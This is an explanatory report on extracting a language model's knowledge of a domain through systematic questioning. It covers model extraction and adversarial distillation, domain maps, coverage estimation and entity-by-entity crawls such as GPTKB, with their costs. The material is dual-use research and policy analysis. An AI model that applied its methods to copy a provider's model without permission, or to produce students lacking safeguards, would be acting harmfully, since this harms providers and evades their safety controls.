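# Epistemic distillation attacks: copying a language model's knowledge of a domain by systematic questioning

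## What it means to copy a model's knowledge by questioning it

An epistemic distillation attack is an attempt to copy most of a language model's knowledge of one domain, such as tropical medicine or European cheese, by asking the model a long series of small questions and keeping the answers. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its developers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the predictions fit a very large body of text. Through this process, the weights come to encode facts as well as grammar. The company that runs the model, called its provider, usually keeps the weights on its own machines and sells access through an interface that lets customers send text and receive text in response.

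Security researchers call it black-box access when an attacker can use a model only through its interface. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) defines the strictest form, in which the interface returns only the response, without probabilities for individual tokens (the word fragments a model works in), a record of where a statement came from, or a trace of the internal computation. Some interfaces also return token probabilities, which give a copier more information, but the attack can work without them.

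Questioning can copy a model's knowledge because the answer to a factual question contains the fact. A customer who asks what milk goes into Brie and reads "cow's milk" no longer needs the model for that fact. Researchers often store such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Brie, made from, cow's milk).

Asking a model for everything at once does not work. When Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, 2025) asked ChatGPT how many individual people it knew, it replied that it did not "know" any. They then counted 1,200,692 people in GPTKB v1.5, a database that Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (*GPTKB v1.5*, 2025) had built by questioning OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 about one subject after another.

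Even very long questioning copies only part of what the model holds. The wording of a question affects the answer, so the result is always a lower bound, as *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) acknowledges of its own method. Some of what is copied is also false. In *GPTKB Studio*, Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026) collected statements about San Francisco from the model GPT-6-Luna, including one that the Transamerica Pyramid has two wings near its base, when they are near the top. "Knowledge" in this literature therefore means what the model states when asked, right or wrong. Some of these researchers prefer the word "beliefs", though philosophers still dispute whether either word fits.

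### Distillation, with permission and without

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which here is the target model. *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how the practice changed. Engineers first used it to compress a large network into one small enough to run on a phone, training the student to match the teacher's full table of probabilities. Large commercial models do not expose that full table, so the work shifted to writing prompts that draw out a particular ability or body of knowledge.

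Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, write the procedure down formally. The operator, the person or organisation running the extraction, sends N prompts x₁, …, x_N to the target model M and keeps the pairs (xᵢ, M(xᵢ)). The operator then looks for the student M′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ L(M′(xᵢ), M(xᵢ))

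Here L measures how far the student's answer is from the target's. Zhao and colleagues present this formula as the definition of a model extraction attack, but it doesn't include whether the target's owner gave permission, so a company could minimise the same sum to make a smaller version of its own flagship model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation by whether the developer permits it. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) on the subject classes distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or under the permissive licence of an open model, and as adversarial when someone trains a student on outputs obtained through covert or indirect access, often in breach of the developer's terms. The Forum's main worry is safety, because a student can pick up the target's abilities without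 the refusals and other safeguards that the developer added.

A bill before the US Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would create a public list of "model extraction" attackers and authorise sanctions against them. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that otherwise supports the bill, objects that its definition is too broad and relies heavily on violations of terms of service. The objection has some merit, since providers write their own terms and could forbid things that nobody would ordinarily call theft.

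### The parts of the attack, and its names

An epistemic distillation attack combines a domain map, systematic questioning and the accumulation of answers. The domain map is the operator's list of the entities or topics in the domain and the questions to ask about each. For cheese, it might include a thousand cheeses and ten properties, such as milk, region and ageing time, which makes ten thousand slots to fill. Systematic questioning, which this report calls tiling, means working through those slots with few gaps and little repetition. Accumulation means filing each answer under its slot, so that the operator can see what is missing and state the coverage, which is the share of a named set of slots that has an answer.

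Accumulating the answers matters most. If a curious customer asks two hundred questions about cheese and keeps none of the replies, the provider gives up only the service it sold.

One published method, *MapSteal* (Li, Zhang and Dong, 2026), comes close to this description. The operator starts with a small set of questions, 35 for medicine. Each time the target model answers, it also proposes further things to ask. Software discards duplicates and malformed proposals and adds the rest to a growing map. When the collection reaches its limit of about 500 question-answer pairs, the operator trains a student model on it. Li and colleagues want to train a better student and state that they are not trying to establish complete coverage of a domain. Their aim is more modest than the one in the definition above.

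The name "epistemic distillation attack" is not standard, and it can lead a reader astray. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, use nearly the same words for something unrelated, a way of using small models to estimate how uncertain a large one is. The relevant research goes by other names:

- "Domain knowledge stealing" is the term of Li, Yuan and colleagues, in *Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models*, who set out to train a student on a specialised field without any prior list of its concepts.
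- "Knowledge materialization" is the usual term among the Dresden researchers behind GPTKB, though *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) also has "knowledge crawling". Their name for the finished product is an "epistemic twin", which *Epistemic Twins* (2026) proposes as a tool for analysing and auditing models.
- "Model extraction" is the general term in computer security, and covers the copying of image classifiers as well as language models.
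- "Adversarial distillation" is the Forum's term and, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, also the one in current US policy debate, alongside the "model extraction attacks" of the House bill. Google uses "model extraction attacks" and "distillation attacks" interchangeably, as PYMNTS's *Google Warns Against Thieves Using APIs to Clone AI Models* reported.

These terms overlap but don't mean the same thing. Knowledge materialization involves no adversary and need not produce a student model, and adversarial distillation mostly concerns reasoning and coding. Results about one may therefore not apply to another.

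### What the attack is not

Copying a model's knowledge is most easily confused with copying a skill. A skill is a procedure that works on new inputs. For example, an operator can collect ten thousand worked algebra solutions so that a student model learns to solve equations that appear in none of them. Facts do not generalise this way. Learning that Brie is made from cow's milk does not help the student work out which milk is used for Manchego. The number of answers needed to copy a domain's facts therefore grows with the size of the domain, whereas the number needed to copy a skill can level off early.

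Some experimental evidence supports the difference. In *"Yes, My LoRD."* (2024), students picked up domain-specific abilities from fewer than a hundred queries and improved only slightly after that, but the method could do poorly on tasks that required extra knowledge, such as translation and question answering. The MapSteal results are consistent with this, though Li and colleagues do not make the comparison. Their mid-sized student averaged about 45.2% on three medical benchmarks before any training, 47.3% after training on 40 question-answer pairs and 48.9% after 500, so more than half of the gain came from the first 40 pairs. Since forty answers can contain only a little medical knowledge, the student was presumably learning how to approach such questions, or how to use knowledge it already had, at least as much as it was learning new facts.

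This is also why the large campaigns reported in 2026 provide little evidence about factual coverage. The target categories in the Frontier Model Forum's brief are mathematical and scientific reasoning, agentic coding and tool use, image handling, and general reasoning, and do not include factual knowledge of a domain. In September, US security agencies accused six China-based companies of industrial-scale distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarizes the capabilities at issue as reasoning, coding and agentic work.

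Recovering verbatim training text also differs from copying knowledge, because the attacker wants the exact wording. For example, an attacker might get a model to reproduce a private email from its training data, including a phone number. Zhao and colleagues count such an attack as successful when the output is sufficiently similar to an item in the training set. Someone collecting facts can accept them in any wording and doesn't need to know what the training set contained.

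An intruder who downloads a model's weight file from a provider's server gets all of the model's knowledge and skills without asking it any questions. Attackers can also try to work out the weights from a model's behaviour, but Zhao and colleagues judge complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters.

A jailbreak is an attempt to get one forbidden answer from a model, for example by presenting a request for bomb-making instructions as a scene in a novel. An operator copying a model's knowledge of the world's cheeses, by contrast, may never be refused. Defences that look for dangerous content will therefore miss the copying unless the domain itself is dangerous.

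### What the operator gets and the provider loses

An operator may want a searchable store of facts, a student model, or both. GPTKB v1.5 is a store of 100 million triples that cost about $14,000 to build. Users can follow links from entity to entity or run database queries across the whole collection. The target model itself handles such queries badly, as the question about counting persons showed. The store's owner can also inspect an entry, check it against an outside source and correct it. However, the store cannot answer a question if it lacks the relevant facts.

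A student model can at least try to answer questions that a store of recorded answers doesn't cover. It accepts any wording and may combine what it has learned, but its errors are harder to find because they are in its weights rather than in separate rows. The most useful questions to ask also differ. *Let Them Steal* (2026) divides a model's knowledge into a part that improves a student on a given task and a part that makes little or no difference. If the task is answering medical questions, for example, grammar is in the second part. An operator training a student would like to skip that part, while for an operator building a store, an obscure slot matters as much as any other.

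What the operator builds from the answers affects whether the conduct fits the technical definition. In Zhao and colleagues' threat model, the attacker aims to train a student model. An operator who only builds a database falls outside that definition, even though they have the same answers and could later train a student on them.

The most obvious operator is a competitor who wants a specialised product without paying for the research. Li and colleagues, in their work on domain knowledge stealing, give the examples of medicine and finance, where models such as Google's Med-PaLM 2 and Bloomberg's BloombergGPT contain expertise that is expensive to acquire. A smaller firm might want to stop paying for each query, and other operators might want a copy that nobody supervises. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the owner of a copy that runs offline can study it at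 leisure, fine-tune it for harmful purposes, or use it to prepare further attacks on the original.

The provider keeps its model but loses exclusivity, and with it some future revenue and part of the return on its investment. It also loses control, because suspending a customer's account or adding a safeguard to its own model doesn't affect a database or student model on someone else's machine.

### Ordinary questions

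A recurring difficulty with these attacks is that the questions are ordinary. One sequence from the MapSteal experiments starts with the signs of acute appendicitis, then moves to elderly patients, and then to elderly patients with cognitive impairment. A medical student revising for an exam could ask the same questions in the same order.

Longer sequences of questions can also have innocent explanations. Giordano and colleagues released GPTKB Studio, an open research tool that lets anyone choose a model and a topic, run it, and download the resulting database. Auditors also need to ask a wide range of questions. Ghosh and colleagues found that 31.5% of the nationalities recorded in GPTKB v1.5 were American, although the US has about 4% of the world's population. They could report this only because somebody had first asked GPT-4.1 about millions of entities. People who build training sets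 also collect answers in bulk, and many of them have the right to do so. The Frontier Model Forum lists synthetic training data generation among adversarial methods, but adds that every method it lists has benign uses, which makes detection "a significant technical challenge".

A provider that blocked all systematic questioning would also block audits, because an operator and an auditor can send identical requests. They differ in what they have permission to do and in how they use the answers, but the provider can't see either difference in the text it receives.

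## Dividing a domain into questions and measuring coverage

An operator who wants a model's knowledge of cheese usually plans the questions from the top down. The operator divides the domain into topics, the topics into subtopics and the subtopics into entities, then puts the same fixed questions to the model about every entity. (The crawl behind GPTKB works differently, since it finds its subjects in earlier answers.)

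Suppose the operator splits cheese into ten families, such as fresh, blue and washed-rind, splits each family into five regions, and lists ten cheeses for each region. That makes 500 cheeses. The operator then writes twenty questions about each cheese, such as which animal's milk it uses, whether the milk is raw or pasteurised, which country it comes from, how long it ages, and what sort of rind it has. The domain map has 500 × 20 = 10,000 slots. A real map would be less even, because the number of cheeses varies by family and region.

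The operator doesn't need to know much about cheese to do this, because a language model can both divide the subject into questions and answer them.

### Maps written by language models

*Domain Knowledge Distillation from Large Language Model* (Tang, Bruto da Costa and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt by engineers who wanted test scenarios for self-driving cars. They used the browser version of ChatGPT to build an ontology of road driving, a structured list of concepts with their definitions, relationships and properties. They began with three broad headings and one example subheading, "junction". In each round they asked for ten more concepts and a new arrangement of the whole hierarchy. They left definitions, relationships and properties until the hierarchy had settled, because these can change when a concept moves.

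ChatGPT dropped some concepts along the way. Traffic cones were on the list after the ninth round but not after the tenth, and "junction", which the team had added themselves, disappeared partway through. Repeated runs produced many of the same concepts in different arrangements. After some manual repairs the team had 56 concepts, so asking how each one relates to every concept, including itself, would take 56² = 3,136 questions. Tang and colleagues found that asking only about the general concepts and letting the specific ones inherit the answers loses facts. For example, answers about vehicles in general may never mention that one car can tow another.

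*Chain-of-Layer* (Zeng, Bai and colleagues, 2024) addresses a narrower problem, in which the user supplies the list of entities and the model sorts them into a tree one layer at a time. After each layer, a smaller language model ranks the possible parents of each entity, and the software discards any link to a parent outside the top ten to keep early mistakes from spreading down the tree. With GPT-4 and five worked examples, the method recovered about 57% of the direct parent-child links in test trees from WordNet, a database of English words. An operator could accept that result, because a cheese filed under the wrong region still gets its twenty questions, but the method can't add a cheese that is missing from the list.

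More recent work comes largely from people who make synthetic training data, who want variety for much the same reason that an operator wants coverage. In *TreeSynth* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a model writes a few varied sample items, picks the one dimension that best separates them, and then adds any values of that dimension that the samples missed. For cheese, the samples might suggest a split into cow's and goat's milk, and the next step would add sheep and buffalo. The process then repeats inside each branch. If S is the whole domain and s₁, …, sₙ are its parts, the aim is that

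sᵢ ∩ sⱼ = ∅ for i ≠ j, and s₁ ∪ … ∪ sₙ = S.

In words, no two parts overlap, and together they leave nothing out. Overlap would make the operator pay twice for the same answer, and an omission would leave a gap in the copied knowledge. Wang and colleagues instruct a model to produce parts with these properties, but that doesn't guarantee them. For example, a cheese made from both cow's and sheep's milk belongs in two branches unless there is a third for mixed milk. Some dimensions, such as the numbers in a maths problem, also have no complete list of values. For these, the method stops listing values at a set maximum and samples from the possibilities instead.

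*Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) measured how complete generated taxonomies are by comparing them with six that experts had written. Its system, Simula, prompts a model several times for the children of each node, pools the proposals, and has the model criticise and edit the result. For established facts, such as evolutionary trees, Simula's taxonomies contained 74% of the experts' nodes, compared with 52% for a simpler method without the repeated proposals and criticism. For conceptual subjects, such as types of harmful content, the figures were 78% and 50%. Simula therefore missed roughly a quarter of the experts' nodes, about half as many as the simpler method missed.

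An omission high in the tree removes every question beneath it. If the map has no branch for Portugal, and that branch would have held 25 cheeses with 20 slots each, then 500 slots are missing, but the operator's progress figure will still reach 100%. Duplicates also distort the figure, because a cheese listed under two names has twenty extra slots whose answers add nothing. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) describes a taxonomy for synthetic textbooks with 12,657 subfields at its finest level. To avoid inflated coverage, its pipeline removes near-duplicates before finalizing that list. A model then writes 10 to 15 queries for each subfield.

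Even a rough division of a domain into subtopics yields much more than open-ended questioning. In *Probing the Knowledge Boundary*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) questioned the open model Llama-3.1-405B about three areas of machine learning. One strategy kept asking "What else?". Another built a tree of subtopics and questioned the model about each leaf. They used the yield of a small tree, with two branches at each of two levels and so 4 leaves, as their unit of measurement. Asking "What else?" produced less than 0.3 units before it stopped yielding anything new. A tree with five branches at each level, and so 25 leaves, produced about 6.0 units, or twenty times as much. Yield grew almost in proportion to the number of leaves, which suggests that 25 leaves hadn't exhausted the subject. Below about 100,000 tokens, however, Yang and colleagues got a higher yield by having twenty invented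 experts take turns at the topic.

### Coverage of what?

Coverage, the share of a stated set of slots that has an answer, counts wrong answers as well as right ones, so it measures how much the operator has collected and not how good it is. The more common source of confusion is the choice of set. Suppose the operator has 9,000 answers:

- Measured against the operator's own map of 10,000 slots, coverage is 90%. The operator can calculate this exactly. Davidson and colleagues do the same sort of sum when they plan 100 items for 200 combinations of attributes and get a coverage of 0.5.
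- Measured against everything the model knows about cheese, coverage is lower. If the model could answer the twenty questions for 750 cheeses, the set has 15,000 slots and coverage is 60%. Nobody can look this total up, so the operator has to estimate it.
- Measured against everything true about cheese, coverage is lower again. With 1,800 cheeses in the world there would be 36,000 slots, and the operator would have 25% of them, provided that every answer was correct.

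The gaps can be much wider than this in practice. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o 3,000 times to name 50 human diseases. The answers, up to 150,000 names in all, included only 589 different diseases that matched an entry in the Disease Ontology, a reference list of 11,872. Li and colleagues estimated that the model knew about 1,096. The 589 diseases are 54% of that estimate and 5% of the reference list. These names give the operator only the rows of a map, and all the slots still have to be filled.

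Yang and colleagues use a different denominator. They pool the valid answers from all the models they compare and calculate each model's share of the pool. Llama-3.1-405B had 39.0%, the 70-billion-parameter version 36.9% and the 8-billion version 27.3%. This works for comparing models, but adding a fourth model would change the percentages.

Yang and colleagues stop a run when a round adds less than 1% to the collection, when less than 10% of the output is new, when it contains fewer than three new items, or after fifteen rounds. Their small tree had reached this point with about a sixth of what the larger tree later drew from the same model. Saturation shows only that one way of asking no longer yields much that is new. Yang and colleagues therefore define the "extractable knowledge frontier" as a property of the model and the questioning method together.

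### Asking at random and asking in order

The benefit of keeping a map is easiest to see by comparing it with questions drawn at random. Let there be n equally likely slots, and let each question land on one of them regardless of what came before. The chance that a given question misses a given slot is 1 − 1/n. The chance that q questions all miss it is (1 − 1/n)^q, which for large n is very close to e^(−q/n). Expected coverage is therefore about

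1 − e^(−q/n).

For the cheese map, n is 10,000:

| Questions asked | Expected coverage, random | Coverage, tiled |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 39% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 100% |
| 20,000 | 86% | 100% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 100% |

The difference is small at first, because almost every random question lands on an empty slot. Later, most land on slots that already have an answer. When only one slot is left, a random question has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting it, so filling it takes 10,000 questions on average.

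This is the coupon collector's problem, named after a customer who buys cereal until they have one of every coupon. *Analyzing Collection Strategies* (Abraham, Feldman and Yaakobi, 2026) gives the standard results. Collecting k of the n coupons takes about n ln(n/(n − k)) draws, which for 95% of the cheese map is 30,000, matching the table. Collecting all of them takes about n(ln n + 0.577) draws, or 10,000 × (9.210 + 0.577) ≈ 98,000, while tiling takes 10,000 questions. To get two answers for every slot and compare them, the operator needs 20,000 questions with tiling and somewhat over 120,000 with random questioning.

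The operator saves questions by keeping a record of what they have already asked. The order doesn't matter, since someone who crosses off the 10,000 slots in a shuffled order still needs only 10,000 questions.

In practice, questioning without a map would cover less of the domain than the formula predicts, because some slots are more likely to come up than others. *The logarithmic Zipf version of the coupon collector's problem* (2015) cites a proof that equal probabilities give the shortest collection time. If half of the cheese slots are nine times as likely to come up as the other half, expected coverage falls from 63% to 51% after 10,000 random questions, and from 95% to 72% after 30,000. Li and colleagues saw this sort of imbalance in their disease lists, where Alzheimer's disease, asthma and Parkinson's disease came up repeatedly.

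### Estimating what is missing

The operator knows the size of the map but not the extent of the model's knowledge. Statisticians have two well-known ways to estimate how much a sample has missed, and an operator could apply either to the list of cheeses.

I. J. Good published the Good-Turing estimate in 1953, reporting on wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park (*Besting Good–Turing*, 2025). *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines the estimate as the fraction of observations in a sample that occur exactly once. It estimates the "missing mass", the chance that the next observation will be something new. If an operator asks a model to name a cheese 1,000 times, and 60 of the names come up only once, the chance that the next answer is a new cheese is about 60/1,000, or 6%. A cheese named only once was nearly missed, so if there are many such cheeses,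 there are probably many others that the sample missed.

The missing mass is a probability, so it doesn't give the number of cheeses still unseen. A missing mass of 6% could be 60 cheeses with a 0.1% chance each of coming up, or 6,000 with a 0.001% chance each. To estimate the number, Li and colleagues use an extended version of the method, which combines the counts of items seen once, twice, three times and so on to predict how many new items would appear if the questioning continued for a hundred times as long. Their predictions closely matched answers they had held back, but those checks extended the sample by a factor of three at most.

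Some of the resulting totals are hard to believe. The method estimated about 686 diseases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 752 for DeepSeek-V3, but 3,002 for a Llama model with only three billion parameters. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B the estimate was 763, exactly the number already seen, which implies that further questioning would find no more. Clearer instructions and requests for longer lists also tended to raise the estimates, although changing the prompt doesn't add to a model's knowledge. The most likely explanation is that the method measures how varied a model's answers to one particular prompt are, so a model that gives nearly the same fifty diseases every time gets a low total even if it could name many more.

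Capture-recapture compares two lists. Ecologists use it to count fish: they catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. Suppose the operator gets a list of 400 cheeses by asking region by region and another of 350 by asking family by family, and 280 cheeses appear on both. The second list then contains 280/400 = 70% of the first. If it also contains 70% of all the cheeses the model knows, the total is 350/0.7, or

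400 × 350 / 280 = 500.

The two lists together contain 400 + 350 − 280 = 470 different cheeses, so the operator would conclude that only 30 are missing.

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how many cases official registers have missed. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives the conditions it needs: the lists are independent, entries are matched correctly between them, every member of the population has the same chance of capture, and the population doesn't change between lists. Two lists from one model fail the equal-chance condition, because a famous cheese will probably be on both however the operator asks, and an obscure one will probably be on neither.

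The error can be large. Suppose the model can name 1,100 cheeses, of which 300 are famous and 800 obscure. The first list has all 300 famous cheeses and 100 obscure ones, and the second has 270 famous and 80 obscure. The lists share 270 famous cheeses but only 10 obscure ones. They then have 400 and 350 entries and an overlap of 280, as before, so the formula again gives 500. The operator believes that the search is 94% complete when it has found 43% of the cheeses.

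Public health researchers know this bias well. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the formula underestimates the total when presence on one list makes presence on the other more likely, and that checking for this dependence always requires at least a third source. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* repeats a warning that neither independence nor equal chances of capture can be tested directly. A third list from the same model would help little, because the same famous cheeses would be likely to appear on it. A list from a second model would help somewhat more, but that model was probably trained on many of the same web pages.

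Matching names between the lists causes errors in the other direction. If the operator fails to notice that two spellings refer to one cheese, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. The estimate also rises when the model invents a name that appears on only one list.

An outside reference avoids some of this. The operator can draw 100 names at random from a cheese encyclopedia and count how many are on the map. If 62 are, the map covers about 62% of the encyclopedia. This measures coverage against a set that anyone can inspect, though it doesn't show what else the model knows. Davidson and colleagues did essentially this with their expert taxonomies, and Li and colleagues' 5% is the same kind of figure.

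### Slots that are not alike

The calculation of 10,000 questions for 10,000 slots assumes that every question fills exactly one slot, which is wrong in both directions.

One question can fill several slots. A model's description of a cheese may include its milk, country, rind and ageing time. If 500 such descriptions fill eight slots each, they cover 4,000 of 10,000 slots. The remaining 6,000 need one question each, which brings the total to 6,500 questions. Some slots have no answer, such as the name of the mould in a cheese that has none. The operator has to record "not applicable" separately from "not yet answered", or the map will never look finished.

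Other slots take several attempts, often even though the model knows the answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the text preceding it in the original article. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts by this test, but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Letting the models reason recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly.

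The failure rate probably overstates the difficulty for an operator. Calderon and colleagues credited a model with knowing a fact only if it was right more than half the time on each of four questions, two of which ran in reverse, asking for the subject instead of the object. An operator needs only one good answer to one question. Questions like "Where does this cheese come from?" also follow the order of a typical encyclopedia article, which names the cheese first, and models do better in that direction. The reverse direction matters more while the operator is still building the map, because questions like "Which cheeses come from Corsica?" ask for the subject. A generated map may therefore be missing some cheeses that the model could describe if given their names.

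Rare facts are the hardest for a model to recall. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models had encoded popular and obscure facts at rates only a few percentage points apart, but could recall them at rates that often differed by more than 25 points. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) likewise describes recall as skewed toward popular facts. Repeating a question doesn't always help. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases in which a model failed to produce a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, even though tests of its internal knowledge ranked that answer above every incorrect candidate.

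Hard slots can take up most of the questions. Suppose 8,000 of the cheese slots yield an answer at the first attempt, and each attempt at the other 2,000 has a one-in-five chance of success. Those 2,000 slots take five attempts each on average, or 10,000 questions, compared with 8,000 for the rest of the map. An operator who is training a student can ask fewer questions by skipping whatever the student already gets right. An operator who gives up on the hard slots reaches 80% coverage, and the empty slots will mostly be about obscure cheeses, which other sources are also likely to cover least.

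## Crawling a model's knowledge from entity to entity

A crawl is a form of tiling that needs no initial list of entities. The operator asks the model for facts about one name, then asks about the names in the answer, and so on. Search engines find web pages similarly, by following links from pages they already have.

Most of what is publicly known about crawling language models comes from open research into the models' knowledge, much of it by the Dresden group behind GPTKB. These researchers crawl models because a fixed test can only cover facts its designers thought of. An operator could follow the same procedure, so the research is also good evidence of how much systematic questioning can collect and what it costs.

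### The steps of a crawl

The first GPTKB crawl, described in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, questioned OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini. It began with one seed entity, Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who imagined something like hyperlinks in 1945, and then repeated four steps:

1. The software asks the model for everything it knows about the subject, as triples. At least one triple has to give the subject's class, such as "person".
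2. It sorts the objects of those triples into named entities, such as MIT, and literals, which are plain values such as dates. The model does this sorting too, because standard name-recognition tools expect whole sentences.
3. It puts any new entities at the back of a queue.
4. It takes the next entity from the front of the queue and returns to the first step.

This order is called breadth-first search. The crawl processes every entity one link from the seed before any entity two links away, and the researchers call each distance a layer. MIT was one link from Bush, Alan Turing was two and Kyoto was three.

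Each request here covers a whole entity, whereas the cheese map used twenty questions per entity. This takes fewer requests but leaves the amount of information in each answer up to the model. Without guidance, GPT-4o-mini gave similar numbers of triples for famous and obscure subjects, so the team suggested in the prompt 5 or 10 for less popular subjects and 50 to 100 for very popular ones. In the finished database, 860,000 entities have exactly ten triples and 66,000 have exactly fifty, so the amount collected partly reflects the prompt. It also varies by chance. When the team repeated the question about Bush 100 times, 52 answers averaged 21 triples and another 32 averaged 38.

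The collected triples then need tidying, because the model uses many names for the same relation, such as "instanceOf" and "isA". The software sorts relations by frequency and compares each one with all the more common ones, using a score for how similar two phrases are in meaning. It merges a relation r into its closest match if the score exceeds

1.4 × ln f(r) / ln f_max,

where f(r) is the number of times r occurs and f_max is the count for the commonest relation. The threshold can't go below 0.75 or above 0.95. If the commonest relation occurs 3.1 million times, one that occurs 10,000 times needs a score of 0.86, and anything rarer than about 3,000 needs only 0.75. Rare relations therefore merge more easily. This reduced 788,000 relations to 567,000, and the same procedure reduced 103,000 classes to 4,715.

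Similarly worded relations can have different meanings. Ghosh and colleagues found that, in the later GPTKB v1.5, the software had merged "founder" with "founder of", which reverses who founded what.

To find duplicate entities, the first GPTKB compared only people with the same birth date. It merged two entries if their names were similar and 30% of their triples were identical. Other duplicates remained, including five versions of the river Elbe.

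### Scale and price

The earliest crawl of this kind was much smaller. *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (Cohen, Geva and colleagues, 2023) used a method called LMCRAWL to question a version of GPT-3. LMCRAWL first asked which relations applied to an entity, then asked about each relation separately. To discourage guessing, the prompt included example questions that the model had previously got wrong, with "Don't know" as the answer. LMCRAWL also rephrased each relation and kept an answer only if at least two phrasings produced it.

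LMCRAWL went two links from each seed and collected about 70 facts per seed in its development tests. Cohen and colleagues stopped there because going further would require many more paid requests and because one wrong answer can become the subject of several more.

GPTKB dropped the separate questions about relations and sent requests in batches of 10,000 entities, up to 100 batches at a time. It sent requests for 5.8 million entities and got non-empty answers for 2.9 million. Hu and colleagues then ran the method on the larger GPT-4.1 for GPTKB v1.5. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes GPTKB 2.0, which took its facts from GPT-5.1 and used the cheaper GPT-5-mini to sort and match names.

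| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model questioned | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| Cost per 1,000 entities | $1.21 | $2.32 | $4.39 |
| Cost per 10,000 triples | $0.35 | $1.41 | $1.82 |

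The last two rows come from dividing $3,500 by 2.9 million entities, which gives about an eighth of a cent each, and by 101 million triples, which gives about 0.0035 cents each. The cost per correct triple is higher, since many of the triples are wrong or impossible to check, but it is still far lower than with earlier methods. The first GPTKB paper cites estimates of $2 to $6 per triple for databases compiled by hand, and 1 to 15 cents for older automatic methods.

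The entity figures are not directly comparable. The first two crawls count many duplicates, which lowers their apparent cost per entity. GPTKB 2.0 removes most duplicates, but its total includes entities that the crawl had found but not yet asked about. Its reported average of 38.4 triples per entity implies that the model had answered questions on about a million of the 1.6 million entities, at about 0.7 cents each.

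Costs are also hard to predict. The GPTKB team estimated that crawling GPT-4o would cost about $825,000, because its price was 15 times that of GPT-4o-mini and they assumed a model 25 times larger would hold proportionally more knowledge. The GPT-4.1 crawl cost less than a fiftieth of that. It went to the same depth as the first crawl and collected about the same number of triples, without the growth in output the team had expected.

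### Does a crawl end by itself?

A crawl ends when the queue is empty. None of the general-knowledge crawls above is known to have reached that point, and the team stopped the first two at layer 10. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski therefore tested smaller crawls on ancient Babylon, the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory*, and the DAX 40, an index of large German companies. They prompted the model to return nothing for subjects outside the topic.

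They ran each crawl ten times with GPT-4.1-mini, in English, at temperature 0, the setting that makes the choice of each token least random. All thirty crawls ended on their own. The Babylon crawls took about three hours and twenty layers, and found 1,670 entities and 11,671 triples on average. The crawls on the other topics found fewer entities, 163 for the comedy and 274 for the index.

These crawls were also cheap. OpenAI models cost the study about $80 in total, including trial runs, for about sixty crawls, or a little over a dollar each. An operator crawling one narrow domain would pay closer to that than to $14,000, at least with a small model.

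Giordano and Razniewski then varied one setting at a time for the Babylon crawl and compared the entities in each pair of runs using two measures. The exact overlap is the number of names on both lists divided by the number of distinct names across the two lists. If one run lists Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and another lists Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk, the exact overlap is 1/4. The close-match measure is the share of names that have a near-equivalent in the other run, so the two names for the temple can count as a match.

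| What changed between runs | Average entities | Exact overlap | Close matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,670 | 33% | 58% |
| Seed entity | 1,683 | 33% | 58% |
| Temperature raised to 1.0 | 1,706 | 32% | 57% |
| Model (only those that finished) | 1,122 | 27% | 50% |
| Language | 3,896 | 1% | 22% |

Changing the seed made no more difference than repeating the crawl with the same settings, even though the ten seeds ranged from King Hammurabi to *tamkaru*, an obscure term for Babylonian merchants. Raising the temperature also made almost no difference. Changing the language had the largest effect. The Turkish crawl found 412 entities, while the Italian one had found 11,759 when the researchers stopped it. Translating everything into English raised the share of close matches only to 28%.

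The first row of the table shows that two crawls with identical settings find about the same number of entities, but only a third of the exact names are on both lists. Some of the difference is in wording, and some arises because an entity can enter the queue only if an earlier answer names it. Yahweh and the king Tushratta appeared in one run and not in the next because the entities that had led to them were missing. The Celestial Bull, a creature from Babylonian myth, had triples in only two runs out of ten. Obscure entities were the least stable. Exact overlap was 22% for entities missing from Wikidata, a large public database of facts, and 51% for the most popular quarter.

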